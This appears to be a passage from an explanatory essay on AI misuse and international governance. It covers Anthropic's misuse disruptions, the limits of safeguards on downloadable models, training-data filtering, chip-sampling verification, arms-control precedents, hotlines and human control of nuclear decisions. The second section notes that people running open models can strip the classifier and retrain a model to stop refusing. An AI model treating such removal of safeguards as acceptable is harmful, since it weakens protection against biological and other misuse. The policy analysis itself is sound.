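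Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. When it announced these results, the company said that even lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses. Only Anthropic can check that, and it has an interest in the result.

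None of these safeguards can be enforced once someone downloads a model. People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't see their conversations or recall the copies. The EU's rules cover the most powerful downloadable models, but fining a developer doesn't remove the copies people already have.

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts on hazardous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining, and filtering did little harm to its other abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied by a user, and the experiment used small models. The method also depends on every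 developer of a capable open model choosing to use it.

The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. The delay is useful if governments use it to tighten controls on the physical steps of making a weapon, since those controls affect attackers whichever model they use. A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders would reduce the risk more than further safeguards on one company's chatbot.

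### Agreements between states

Measures to prevent war over AI try to make waiting look safer than using force. A government might be willing to wait if it were sure that its rival wasn't about to gain a decisive advantage. Such assurance requires agreed limits on AI and a way to verify them.

Verifying limits on AI training would probably start with chips, because they can be counted. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chops should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from a permitted training run. The sample could be small. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This method would miss chips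 that the country hadn't declared. A limit on chips also becomes weaker as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer of them.

Arms control has both succeeded and failed. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, and the treaty lasted until 2019. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. For a government that kept its word, an AI agreement based on promises alone could be worse than no agreement. Inspections also carry risks, because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to copy it or where to bomb it.

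Hotlines are much easier to agree on. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, not into the fighting. A government could use a hotline to explain that a failure at its data centre was an accident, or to ask whether a rival had caused it. But in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel that Trump and Xi asked their representatives to create in May 2026 will be useful only if both sides answer it in a crisis.

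The two countries agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit would matter most at the last step of the state chain (N3), where a machine might act on a false warning before anyone could question it. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, and compliance would be very hard to verify, because a human who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in control. It also doesn't restrict how powerful either country's AI may become, and fear of that power could lead to an attack.
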